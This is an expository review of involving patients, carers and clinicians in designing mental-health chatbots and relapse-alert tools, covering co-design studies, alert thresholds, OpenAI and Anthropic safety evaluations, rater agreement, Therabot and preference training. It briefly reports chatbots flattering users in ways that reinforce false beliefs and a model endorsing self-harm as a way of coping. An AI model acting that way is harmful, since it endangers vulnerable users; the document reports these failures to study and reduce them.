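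In *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)*, Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues (2026) describe a two-day workshop with 13 Asian, Black and Hispanic or Latino adults aged 18 to 24. Participants first talked to ChatGPT about problems they chose. One, an international student, was exhausted by the duty to repay her parents' sacrifices. ChatGPT advised her to practise self-care and wrongly treated her as an immigrant. It told another participant to open up to a friend, advice that "assumes a culture where mental health is easy to talk about". Four teams then drew storyboards and turned them into sketches of screens. One team imagined a young person asking how to come out to family, and designed a questionnaire covering ethnicity, immigration history, household relationships and subjects to avoid. The chatbot would use the answers in every later conversation.

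This questionnaire would collect the kind of information that could do the most harm if misused. Before the workshop, only one participant named personal privacy breaches as a concern, though several more did afterwards. When privacy came up, participants mostly thought of friends gossiping, and they did not discuss what a company could infer from many small disclosures. Jeon and colleagues suggest that a chatbot explain why it is asking for information and accept general answers. Without giving her ethnicity, a user could then write that her family does not discuss mental health. This would still meet the need that participants identified, but without the feature they proposed.

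In *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK who had diagnoses such as depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder and used language models for support. Their accounts suggest a scope for such tools: they used the models for everyday worries, intrusive thoughts and loneliness, but wanted a human for a crisis, a complicated social situation or a lasting therapeutic relationship. They asked for shorter replies, regular check-ins and control over what the models remember, and some wanted the models to pass information to their therapist.

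Stating this scope in the terms of use is not enough, because a person in crisis may not recognise it, as one interviewee said of people who are suicidal. Developers therefore also need to specify how the chatbot should respond to users who fall outside the scope, and what rate of failing to notice them is tolerable. Interviewees liked being able to steer the conversation, but Purohit and Heuer call this an illusion of control, because a distressed person may steer away from what would help.

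The study excluded people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, partly because psychotic episodes might make their answers less reliable. Yet it cites research that a model's tendency to flatter can reinforce false beliefs in people susceptible to psychosis. The study lacks requirements from these people and from people who tried a chatbot and gave it up.

The TRUSTING project analyses the language of people with psychosis to assess their risk of relapse. Just and colleagues report that people with lived experience helped to design its app for collecting data. GAMIAN-Europe, a federation of patient organisations, set up an advisory board that comments continuously on technical development. The project's 2026 conference summary does not identify a decision that the board changed, so it shows that the board has access to the engineers but does not yet show that it influences them.

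### Setting the threshold for a relapse alert

A hypothetical relapse alert shows how a group could choose which errors to tolerate. Suppose a service monitors 1,000 patients, 10 of whom relapse in a given week. The tool's sensitivity is 80 per cent, so it flags 8 of the patients who relapse and misses 2. Its specificity is 90 per cent, so it raises no alert for 90 per cent of the 990 patients who stay well but wrongly flags the other 99. Staff receive 107 alerts, of which 8, or about 7 per cent, are correct.

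Most alerts are wrong because relapse is rare in any one week, and it may be rarer than this example assumes. Eisner and colleagues note that around half of people relapse within three years of a first episode. At a steady rate, that would be four or five relapses a week per 1,000 patients, and only 3 or 4 per cent of alerts would be right.

A tool like this usually gives each patient a score, and the team chooses the score at which it raises an alert. These three settings are invented but plausible:

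| Setting | Relapses caught | Relapses missed | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| Middle | 8 | 2 | 99 | 7% |
| Loose | 9 | 1 | 248 | 4% |

Moving from the strict setting to the middle one catches 3 more relapses and adds 79 false alarms, or about 26 for each extra relapse caught. Moving from the middle setting to the loose one catches 1 more relapse and adds 149 false alarms. A facilitator can ask participants whether they would accept 26 false alarms to catch one more relapse, and then whether they would accept 149. Someone who would accept neither wants the strict setting, someone who would accept only 26 wants the middle one, and someone who would accept both wants the loose one.

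If one missed relapse is as bad as *W* false alarms, the harm at any alert threshold is *W* × missed relapses + false alarms, and the best threshold has the lowest total. If the model's probabilities are accurate, that means alerting whenever a patient's chance of relapse exceeds 1/(1 + *W*), which is about 2 per cent when *W* is 50.

Patients, carers and clinicians will probably choose different values. For example, a patient who has been through detention might say 20, her father might say 200 because he found her during her last relapse, and the nurse who would answer the alerts might say 50. The patient's value leads to the strict setting, her father's to the loose one and the nurse's to the middle one. The average, 90, also gives the middle setting, which satisfies only the nurse.

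Asking about the reasons for the numbers is more useful. The nurse is concerned about time, since 107 alerts at 20 minutes each would take nearly 36 hours a week. The father is thinking about the relapse that nobody noticed. The patient is worried about what clinicians might do to her after a false alarm, and the group can change how clinicians respond without changing the model.

### Choosing who is alerted

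The people Eisner and colleagues interviewed judged false alarms largely by what they expected to happen next. Several worried less about false alarms than about missed relapses, because they could tell the nurse they were fine. Others feared detention or a higher dose of medication. One recalled that after a worried call from their mother, three members of the care team had been waiting to detain them. Some feared instead that overworked staff would do nothing, and one expected patients to wait days for a response.

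A specification should therefore set the alert threshold and the response to an alert together. If the service guarantees that an alert can lead only to a friendly phone call, and that nobody will change a patient's treatment because of the alert alone, the patient in the example might raise her number well above 20. She might also want the service to delete false alerts from her record, which one interviewee made a condition of taking part.

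Interviewees disagreed about who should receive an alert first. Many wanted it themselves, as a "wake-up call". Others thought an unexpected warning might frighten them into a relapse, and preferred to hear it from a clinician or someone they trusted. They were willing to involve relatives only with the patient's consent. One man worried about how a message saying his mood was low would affect his wife. Another interviewee hoped alerts would reach a carer they sometimes hid things from.

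Two thresholds could accommodate much of this. Crossing the loose threshold would send the patient a question and notify nobody else. One interviewee suggested that a phone could ask someone who had stayed at home for days whether they were enjoying it. Crossing the strict threshold would alert a nurse, who would telephone the patient. The father would be told only what his daughter had agreed to share while she was well.

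The weak point of this arrangement is that a person who is relapsing may be the last to notice, as interviewees observed. Patients could decide in advance whether an unanswered question should go to the nurse. EMPOWER, an existing relapse app, already includes some human judgement. According to *Developing a Hypothetical Implementation Framework of Expectations for Monitoring Early Signs*, the app spends 28 days learning each person's usual variation, a clinician then reviews significant changes, and peer workers help to personalise the questions.

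The interviews are a limited guide because Eisner and colleagues asked about a system that did not yet exist, and everyone they interviewed was in contact with mental health services and well enough to take part. People who avoid services because they fear detention may want stricter thresholds than these interviewees did.

### Whether passive data shut patients out

A relapse alert could use answers that patients type in. Developers are also drawn to passive data, such as location, movement, sleep or typing rhythm, which phones and watches record without effort by the user. Skorburg, O'Doherty and Friesen (2024), in *Persons or Data Points?*, argue that collecting data this way is in tension with participation.

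Participatory research, they write, depends on valuing lived experience and on people being able to speak for themselves, and common machine learning methods work against both. For example, when a model predicts readmission from clinical notes, a patient describes her anxiety, a psychologist summarises it, perhaps days later, and the model reduces the summary to numbers. The researchers who build the model are at least two steps away from what she said.

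Passive data can be just as remote. One team predicted depression from Instagram photographs using features such as average colour and brightness. A photograph is already a crude indicator of its owner's state of mind, and its colours are an even more indirect one. Another team used typing patterns to predict scores on depression and mania scales. These scales count symptoms but leave out side effects, housing and friendships, which may matter more to patients, and nobody asks patients whether the scales represent them.

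One objection is that an accurate prediction may be worth this loss. Skorburg and colleagues give three replies. The first is that this way of thinking conflicts with participation and its benefits. That is true, but anyone who raises the objection has already accepted that loss. The second is that it treats people as data points instead of persons. This is persuasive when a company gathers data for its own ends, but less so when a patient wears a watch because she wants an early warning, much as she might agree to a blood test. The third is that people tend to dislike these methods when researchers ask them. Of 509 people who began the Instagram survey, 221 refused to share their data, even after privacy guarantees.

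People with psychosis gave Eisner and colleagues more mixed answers, though more were willing than unwilling to share alerts with clinicians. One participant, after experiences of doctors acting on false reports, welcomed phone monitoring because the information would come from the patient without a "middle man".

Reporting one's own symptoms also takes effort. In *Development and Long-Term Acceptability of ExPRESS, a Mobile Phone App* (2019), most patients were happy to answer weekly questions about early signs of relapse for more than six months. Users of ClinTouch, an app that asked several times a day, had been unwilling to continue beyond two weeks. A later ClinTouch study, *Early psychosis service user views on digital remote monitoring* (2025), found that the questions helped people understand their symptoms but lowered some people's mood. Collecting data passively would avoid that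 effect on mood.

The interviews also contain a better reply to the accuracy objection than the three above. Interviewees expected passive data to produce more false alarms than patients' own reports, because sensors miss the context. Exercise raises the heart rate, as stress does, and one interviewee slept until one in the afternoon a few times a week just for pleasure. If they are right, leaving out the patient's account makes predictions worse. A team could test this by counting false alarms before and after patients have a chance to explain the data.

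Skorburg and colleagues do not oppose machine learning in mental health, and they accept that language analysis need not be anti-participatory. Their argument is strongest against projects that take people's data without ever consulting them. CONNECT, the project behind the 58 interviews, plans to combine sensor data with patients' own reports. It has a panel of 12 people with personal or family experience of psychosis, and four people with psychosis helped to analyse the interviews. Such a panel can challenge the definition of relapse or ask the team to leave out location data, but it cannot speak for an individual patient on a given day, so the tool should ask the patient before alerting anyone else.

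### The option of not building

Most of these projects chose their technology before involving participants. Grové set out to make a chatbot, Jeon and colleagues recruited people who used a chatbot at least weekly, and CONNECT had decided to build an algorithm before its interviews began. Unsurprisingly, participants talked mostly about what the tool should be like.

*Using artificial intelligence to address mental health inequalities* (Morgan and Cogan, 2024) reports a study with ten members of an English mental health organisation run by people with lived experience. Three peer researchers worked on the study with a mental health professional, and the team made a film of an imaginary news broadcast from 2042 for members to discuss. One member thought that AI might eventually detect a coming crisis, and that what mattered was "the choice as to whether you let it in or not". Participants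 saw technological change as inevitable and beyond their control. People who believe this may not try to refuse a tool even when they could.

Almost all the interviewees with psychosis agreed that patients should be free to decline a relapse algorithm without losing care. Some feared that clinicians would label refusal as non-compliance. But an individual right to opt out may not be enough. If a clinic moves nurses from home visits to answering alerts, patients who declined the tool lose their visits too. Patients therefore also need a say in whether the service adopts the tool.

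A group could reasonably refuse the alert in the example. A service that cannot find 36 hours a week to answer alerts would leave patients waiting for help that the tool had led them to expect. One interviewee said this would feel like rejection. A weekly questionnaire with a simple rule for contacting a nurse, or extra hours for a peer worker, might meet the same need with less intrusion. A team should compare the model with these alternatives before building it.

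The case for building is stronger where people would otherwise have no support. One of the people Purohit and Heuer interviewed had turned to a chatbot while facing a wait of four months or more for professional help, and interviewees generally wanted safeguards instead of bans. The young adults in the workshop run by Jeon and colleagues disagreed about this. One compared chatbots to harm reduction for drug users, and thought imperfect support was better than none for someone without insurance or living with an abusive family. Another wanted chatbots to send people to human help as soon as possible.

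Rejecting a relapse alert means that nobody's phone is monitored, but if a clinic rejects a support chatbot, many patients will go on using ChatGPT, which the clinic did not design and cannot supervise. Participants deciding about a chatbot should therefore compare it with what people already use.

A team that wants refusal to be a real option has to raise it before spending most of its money, and agree in advance what would stop the project. In the example, the group might decide to stop if fewer than one alert in ten is correct at a sensitivity it can accept, or if the clinic will not pay for someone to respond. Stopping early does less harm than withdrawing a tool patients have come to rely on. Participants should receive the same payment whatever they decide. Funders would have to cooperate, because a team whose grant pays only for software cannot spend it on a peer worker instead.

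## Clinicians' guidelines and ratings as training material

Once a team has decided what a support chatbot should do, it still has to get a language model to do it. A psychiatrist's judgement must be turned into sample answers, scores or written instructions before it can affect the model. Companies have mostly asked clinicians to supply this material.

### From a written rule to a trained model

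The work usually starts with a behaviour guideline, a written description of wanted and unwanted replies in one kind of conversation. OpenAI calls its guidelines "taxonomies". Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an example of a wanted reply. A user believes that aircraft are hovering over the house, stealing thoughts and inserting new ones, and begs for it to stop. ChatGPT acknowledges the user's fear, states that no aircraft can insert thoughts, leads a calming exercise and suggests contacting a professional, a friend or a crisis line.

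Clinicians can contribute at each step towards such a reply. The entries for ratings and measurement are invented.

| Step | What clinicians can provide | In the conversation about aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline | A description of wanted and unwanted behaviour | Take the fear seriously without confirming the belief |
| Model answers | Complete replies for the model to imitate | A calm reply that suggests someone to contact |
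| Ratings | Judgements of replies that models have written | "Undesired" for a reply that speculates about the pilots' motives |
| Measurement | Difficult conversations and criteria for scoring them | Thirty messages of growing alarm before the plea for help |

When clinicians write model answers, training adjusts the chatbot's settings until it is more likely to produce words like theirs in reply to similar messages. Ratings only show which replies are better, so engineers commonly train a second model to predict the raters' preferences and then adjust the chatbot towards replies that this second model scores highly. They can also use ratings to train a classifier, a program that flags dangerous messages, or as the answer key for a test. A cheaper option is to skip training and put the guideline into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation.

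*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which about 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to adapt a model to a specialised task. Ten clinicians writing a hundred answers each could therefore shape how a chatbot talks to millions of people, so it matters whether a different ten would have written similar answers.

### OpenAI's work with more than 170 clinicians

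The most detailed company account of this process concerns an update that OpenAI released on 3 October 2025 to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. The update targeted psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot.

OpenAI describes five steps. It maps the types of harm, then begins to measure them with tests, real conversations and user research. Next it reviews its definitions and policies with outside experts in mental health and safety. It then retrains the model and changes the product, for instance by adding reminders to take breaks. Finally it measures again and repeats the process where necessary. The expert review comes after OpenAI has decided what counts as harm and how to start measuring it. On the scale from consult to lead, this review is closest to "involve".

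The clinicians came from a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them (psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners) did at least one of four tasks: writing ideal responses, analysing the model's responses, rating their safety, or giving general advice. OpenAI does not say how many did each task, so some of the 170 may only have given general advice. It also does not say whether the ideal responses were used as training examples or as a standard for comparison.

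OpenAI measured the results in three ways.

| Problem | Fall in non-compliant replies in actual use | Fall in undesired replies, as rated by clinicians | Compliant replies in automated tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% (677 responses) | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (630 responses) | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% (507 responses) | 50% and 97% |

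The columns use different baselines. For actual use and the automated tests, OpenAI compared the new model with the August version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, an older model. This may partly explain why the clinicians found smaller improvements. In the automated tests on psychosis and mania, for example, non-compliant replies fell from 73 per cent to 8 per cent, a reduction of almost 90 per cent, whereas clinicians saw a reduction of about 40 per cent. Another possible reason is that language models score the automated tests and may be more lenient than psychiatrists.

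The clinicians' figures are also relative. A fall of 39 per cent could mean going from 50 undesired replies in 100 to about 30, or from 5 to about 3, and OpenAI does not publish the starting rate. The clinicians rated only difficult conversations, so neither rate would apply to ordinary use.

The estimates for actual use depend on finding the relevant conversations, which are rare. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07 per cent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) note in *Beyond the Flag* that the second figure amounts to more than 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI concedes that a detection system broad enough to be useful will flag some harmless conversations. It will also miss some dangerous ones, which the estimate leaves out. People who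 only hint at suicide are probably the easiest to miss, and they may also receive the worst replies.

### What OpenAI's figures cannot show

The 65 to 80 per cent reductions were measured against OpenAI's own guideline. They show that the model now follows the guideline more closely, which is an improvement only if the guideline is sound. If a flat statement that no aircraft can insert thoughts led some people with psychosis to stop confiding in anyone, the model could comply better while its effect on those people got worse, and the figures would not show it.

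The clinicians' ratings are a partial check, because clinicians could object to a reply even if it followed the guideline. OpenAI calls these raters independent, but they came from the same network that wrote the ideal responses, and OpenAI does not say that different people did the two jobs. Clinicians who helped to define a good reply would naturally approve of a model that gives such replies.

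OpenAI's comparison of a new model with old ones also cannot show how much of the improvement came from the clinicians. The new model may have improved because engineers had collected more examples of failures or had made mental health a priority. OpenAI reports no test that isolates the clinicians' contribution. Such a test would need two versions of the same model, one trained on material from OpenAI's staff alone and the other on material that clinicians had written or corrected. Other clinicians would then rate both without knowing which was which.

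Patients and carers do not appear in the account, and users appear only as the source of conversations and the subjects of user research. Clinicians therefore stood in for the people who would read the replies, and the example about aircraft suggests that this may have made the replies too long. The reply in that example is clinically careful, but it has several headed parts, a five-step exercise, a list of people to contact and a closing question, which is a lot to read for someone who believes that their thoughts are being stolen. The people with mental health diagnoses whom Purohit and Heuer interviewed had asked for shorter replies.

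Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has described a broader arrangement in which the International Association for Suicide Prevention is convening clinicians, researchers and people who have lived with thoughts of suicide or self-harm to advise on how Claude should handle conversations about these subjects. Anthropic says this advice will inform training, product design and evaluation. The work had only just begun when the company announced it, so the announcement describes a way for people with lived experience to influence training but no changes resulting from their advice.

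### Results in later models

A company that improves one model has to repeat much of the work for the next. The evidence comes from system cards, the documents AI companies publish about a new model's abilities and risks.

In October 2025 the share of replies without disallowed content in difficult mental health conversations rose from 0.273 to 0.926, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The next model, GPT-5.1 Instant, scored 0.883 on this test, against 0.944 for the October version, and OpenAI called the drop a slight regression. Because the October version scored 0.926 in the first document and 0.944 in the second, small differences may reflect changes in the test, or chance. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 then did better than GPT-5.1 on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance.

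By 2026 OpenAI was using a harder test, in which a simulated user responds to what the model writes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, reports that 9.9 per cent of messages from the new default model for paying ChatGPT users failed to comply with policy on self-harm, up from 3.3 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI acknowledged that the regression was statistically significant. It released the model anyway, because undesirable replies had not increased in trials with real users, and promised to investigate the discrepancy.

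A month later GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra's training included examples of how to respond to signs of mental health problems. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna performed about as well as the models they replaced.

Anthropic runs similar but stricter tests, in which a conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. The company's policy experts write a description of a user, and another Claude model plays that user. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, the model responded harmlessly to 99.3 per cent of single messages that posed a potential risk of suicide or self-harm. It behaved appropriately in only 60 per cent of longer conversations, with a margin of error of 14 points, but in 94 per cent when given the system prompt that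 Anthropic uses on its own website.

Anthropic and OpenAI count different things, so Anthropic's 60 per cent and OpenAI's 0.901 do not show that OpenAI's model is safer. If 90 per cent of messages were acceptable and errors fell at random, only about 35 per cent of conversations with ten replies would be free of errors. In practice errors probably cluster in a few conversations, so the figure would be higher.

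System prompts matter for participation because clinicians and patients can read them and suggest changes of wording, which nobody can do with a trained model's parameters. When Anthropic's experts found that Fable 5.1 sometimes endorsed self-harm as a way of coping, by acknowledging that it can bring relief, the company added instructions to its website's system prompt before release, which partly fixed the problem. In June, it had dealt with earlier regressions on suicide and self-harm mainly in the same way. Such instructions take effect immediately, but they do not automatically protect users of other companies' products built on the same model, so Anthropic has to urge those products' developers to add comparable safeguards.

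Some of the experts' judgements were clinical. They were pleased that the model less often suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as holding ice cubes, because research has not shown that these meaningfully reduce it. They also approved when it stopped promising that calling a crisis line would never lead to contact with emergency services. Other judgements are harder to assign to one profession. The experts criticised the model for sometimes validating users' fears about seeking help and mildly amplifying their bad experiences with crisis services. A clinician may worry that such a reply will discourage the user from calling again, but someone who was detained after an earlier call may find it the only honest reply. Asking people with that experience would have been useful.

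Anthropic launched Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.1, on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Because new models come out every few months, clinicians' ratings go out of date quickly, but a good guideline or a set of difficult conversations can be reused.

Testing by an outside organisation avoids the problem of developers evaluating their own models. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), Mpathic had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, and ran them on major companies' models. The models generally handled explicit risk better than ambiguous cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest combined score for safety and helpfulness. An outside test still relies on the judgement of particular clinicians, so its value depends on how far others would agree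 with them.

### How to measure agreement

OpenAI's clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable in 71 to 77 per cent of cases. This overstates how reliable their ratings were, because they would have agreed on many responses by chance.

Suppose that two clinicians each judge the same 100 replies, each calls 30 of them bad, and they agree on 74.

| | Clinician B: bad | Clinician B: good |
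|---|---|---|
| Clinician A: bad | 17 | 13 |
| Clinician A: good | 13 | 57 |

If both had judged at random while still calling 30 per cent bad, they would both have said "bad" 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and both "good" 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7). Chance alone would therefore have produced 58 per cent agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how far they got from that level towards perfect agreement:

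κ = (0.74 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.16 / 0.42 ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than expected by chance. In the table, where kappa is 0.38, clinician A called 30 replies bad, and clinician B considered 13 of those good. If a company trained its model to avoid everything A disliked, B would consider nearly half of those corrections unnecessary.

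Kappa also depends on how common bad replies are. With 74 per cent agreement, kappa would be 0.48 if each clinician called half the replies bad, but only 0.19 if each called a fifth bad. OpenAI describes its clinicians' reliability as "fair" but publishes neither a kappa nor the share of bad replies, so readers cannot calculate kappa themselves. If each clinician called 30 per cent of replies bad, agreement of 71 to 77 per cent would mean a kappa of about 0.31 to 0.45.

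Kappa in this form suits yes-or-no judgements. For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in the scores comes from real differences between the replies:

ICC = variation between replies / (variation between replies + variation between raters + unexplained variation)

The ICC is 1 if three raters agree on the score for each reply and the scores vary between replies. It is close to 0 if the scores depend mostly on who is rating.

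### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues applied this measure to chatbot replies. They wrote 90 messages that a person with mental health difficulties might send, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the person described it. Four language models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) answered each one. Three certified psychiatrists practised using the scales in a 90-minute session. They then independently scored all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written each reply.

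The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) ranged from 0.09 for boundaries and ethical disclaimers to 0.30 for active listening. By a common convention, anything below 0.40 is poor. Boundaries and ethical disclaimers refers to how clearly a reply conveys what a chatbot is and what it cannot do. Across all eight qualities the ICC was 0.27, so only about 27 per cent of the variation in scores reflected differences between the replies.

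The psychiatrists differed most over replies where mistakes are most dangerous. Jafari and colleagues measured how far scores were, on average, from the mean for each reply. The average distance was 0.60 both for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and for those that risked reinforcing hallucinations. It was 0.57 for replies that risked supporting self-harm and 0.46 for those that risked punishing behaviour linked to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). For comparison, scores of 3, 4 and 5 for the same reply give an average distance of 0.67. The difference between the suicide and ADHD replies was statistically significant but small, about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale.

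The psychiatrists disagreed consistently about boundaries. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that psychiatrist A gave a 4. In interviews afterwards, C explained that a reply earned a high mark only if it reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not to a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Psychiatrist B worried more about replies that are safe but so cold that the person closes the chat and never tries again.

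### Near-perfect agreement on suicide risk

Psychiatrists can agree closely when they rate suicide risk in online posts. Krishnan and colleagues collected 516 posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, and one psychiatrist sorted them into four levels based on the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale. Indicator covers posts that mention suicide without personal risk, such as concern for a friend. Ideation covers hopelessness or a wish not to exist, without a plan. Behavior covers active thoughts with signs such as looking into methods, and Attempt covers past or imminent attempts. Each level implies a response, from providing resources to treating the situation as an emergency.

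Two other psychiatrists independently sorted 20 of the posts, using only the written definitions. Krishnan and colleagues calculated a quadratically weighted kappa, in which a disagreement of two levels counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. Kappa was 0.94 to 0.96 for the three pairs of psychiatrists. Each pair disagreed on only two or three of the 20 posts, and never by more than one level.

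This evidence is weaker than it appears from the figures, as Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge. The other 496 labels come from a single psychiatrist, who also wrote the definitions. All three raters work in the same hospital department, whereas Jafari and colleagues chose raters who differed in specialty and outlook. Many of the posts also come from the two ends of the scale, and it is easier to agree that a concerned friend and a person writing a goodbye note are at different levels than to agree on which of two passable chatbot replies is better.

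Even so, the contrast is plausible. The psychiatrists sorting posts were judging the danger from a person's words, which they do regularly and with a shared vocabulary. The psychiatrists scoring replies were judging what a machine should say to a stranger, for which their profession has no settled standard. Companies could therefore rely more on clinicians' agreement when teaching a model to recognise risk than when teaching it what to say next. But agreement does not guarantee accuracy. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' predictions of suicide were only slightly better than chance.

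The Reddit study, unlike OpenAI's figures, compares systems with and without a clinician's written definitions. OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content that breaks its rules, tended to put too many posts in the most severe category. It scored 0.395 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to each severity level. A language model given the psychiatrist's definitions in its prompt scored 0.562 without extra training, and a model trained on the labelled posts did no better. The comparison somewhat favours the definitions, because the same psychiatrist wrote them and supplied the correct answers, and because the moderation tool was built for another purpose. But it suggests that a page of careful clinical definitions can be more useful than hundreds of labels. Such definitions may also have legal value in California, where a law in force since January 2026 requires companion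 chatbots to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation".

### Noise to average away or a difference to preserve

When raters disagree, developers usually average their scores, on the theory that individual errors cancel out. If disagreement among clinicians is mostly error, the remedy is to hire more of them. The reliability of an average of *k* raters follows from the reliability *R* of a single rater:

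reliability of the average = *kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*)

With *R* at 0.27, averaging three psychiatrists' ratings gives a reliability of about 0.53, which is rated only fair. Averaging nine would bring it above 0.75, the conventional threshold for excellent. For boundaries, where *R* is 0.087, reaching that threshold would take 32 psychiatrists.

Part of the disagreement may be error. Each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so nobody knows whether they would have given the same scores a week later. This version of the ICC also counts it as disagreement when one rater is stricter than another. If C always gave one point less than A, a training method based on comparing pairs of replies would get the same preferences from both. And if most replies from modern models are fairly similar, there is little real variation between them, so even slight differences between raters will make the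 ICC low.

None of this explains the boundaries scores. C and A each applied a definite but different rule about reminders, and each could defend it. Jafari and colleagues argue that further discussion would have meant one psychiatrist giving up a professional conviction, or all three drifting towards a group view. They think the three hold different clinical philosophies, centred on safety, engagement and cultural context. That goes a little further than the evidence, since each philosophy has only one representative and the psychiatrists explained their reasoning after scoring. The paper also treats harm inconsistently. It describes 5 as the best score on every scale, yet interprets C's high scores for harm, about 4.7, as a sign that C saw more danger. If 5 does mean best, C found the replies safe but inadequate, which is a different philosophy from the one described.

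Averaging such differences is a decision in itself. Suppose that the psychiatrists score two versions of a reply to someone in distress, one of which includes a reminder that the user is talking to an AI. These scores are invented:

| | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the reminder | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.3 |
| With the reminder | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.7 |

Training on the average scores would push the model towards reminders because C uses a wider range of scores, even though A is indifferent to reminders and B thinks they make the reply worse. If the developer counted preferences instead, B and C would tie. Neither method establishes what is best for the user, but the choice between them determines what the chatbot will say.

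Averaging is appropriate when clinicians disagree but would change their scores if asked again. When they would stand by their scores and give reasons, the developer should make the decision openly and record who disagreed. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to declare their approach before they start, keeping each group's scores separate, and publishing the level of agreement for each quality. They also recommend more cautious behaviour or human review when experts strongly disagree. That last proposal needs care because people also disagree about how cautious a system should be. Directing every doubtful case to a professional may protect someone in acute danger but leave a person who cannot afford one with nobody to talk to. Patients and carers have as strong a claim as psychiatrists to a say in that choice, since they live with the consequences.

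### Therabot

A specialised tool can avoid some of these conflicts by choosing one approach to therapy from the start. The best-known example is Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College in the United States. According to Nicholas Jacobson, who led the project, an early version trained on online conversations about mental health responded to despair by expressing despair itself, and another trained on therapy transcripts picked up therapists' stock phrases. The team, which included psychologists and psychiatrists, then wrote its own training conversations, based largely on cognitive behavioural therapy. Clinicians' writing was therefore the main source of the chatbot's therapeutic behaviour, not just a correction to an existing model.

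Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They recruited 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list. Among participants with depression, scores on a 27-point symptom questionnaire had fallen after four weeks by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 in the waiting-list group. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.9 and 4.2 points. Participants with anxiety or eating concerns also improved more with Therabot. Across the three conditions, the advantage was about 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations, which is moderate to large.

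Unlike OpenAI's results, these measure whether people felt better, and they did not depend on the developers' own idea of a good reply. They still do not isolate the clinicians' contribution. Staff monitored the conversations and intervened 15 times over participants' safety and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice, so human supervision was part of the treatment. Comparison with a waiting list also tends to make a treatment look more effective, because people on the list know they are receiving nothing. The trial had no group using a general-purpose chatbot, which would have shown whether thousands of clinician-written exchanges made a difference.

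## Patients' preferences as a training signal

Therabot's developers wrote out what they thought good therapy sounds like. A team can also let the people who will use a chatbot compare its replies, then train it on their choices. This is a form of preference training, which adjusts a language model towards the responses that people, or stand-ins for them, prefer. Participatory projects seldom let patients influence the model itself, but preference training can let them do so just by choosing between two replies.

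### From a choice to a changed model

The team takes a user's message, has the model write two or more replies, and asks someone which is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train the chatbot on these choices directly, without the second model that usually predicts them. Their method trains the chatbot to reduce a quantity called the loss, which is large when the chatbot disagrees with the people who chose:

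loss = −average of log σ( β log [π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] )

Here *x* is the user's message, *y₁* the preferred reply and *y₂* the rejected one. π(y₁|x) is the probability that the model in training answers *x* with *y₁*, and π₀(y₁|x) is the same probability for a copy of the model frozen before this training. The first fraction measures how much more likely training has made the preferred reply, and the second does the same for the rejected one. The developers set β (beta), and a larger β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy. The logarithms are natural. σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability. The average runs over all the pairs that people have judged.

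The method assumes that every reply has a hidden score and that the chance of someone choosing one reply over another depends only on the difference between their scores. The expression inside σ( ), here called the preferred reply's lead, is the model's estimate of that difference. Before training, both fractions equal 1, so the lead is 0, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. As training makes preferred replies more likely and rejected ones less likely, the lead grows and the loss falls. Pairs that the model still has in the wrong order have more influence on each adjustment.

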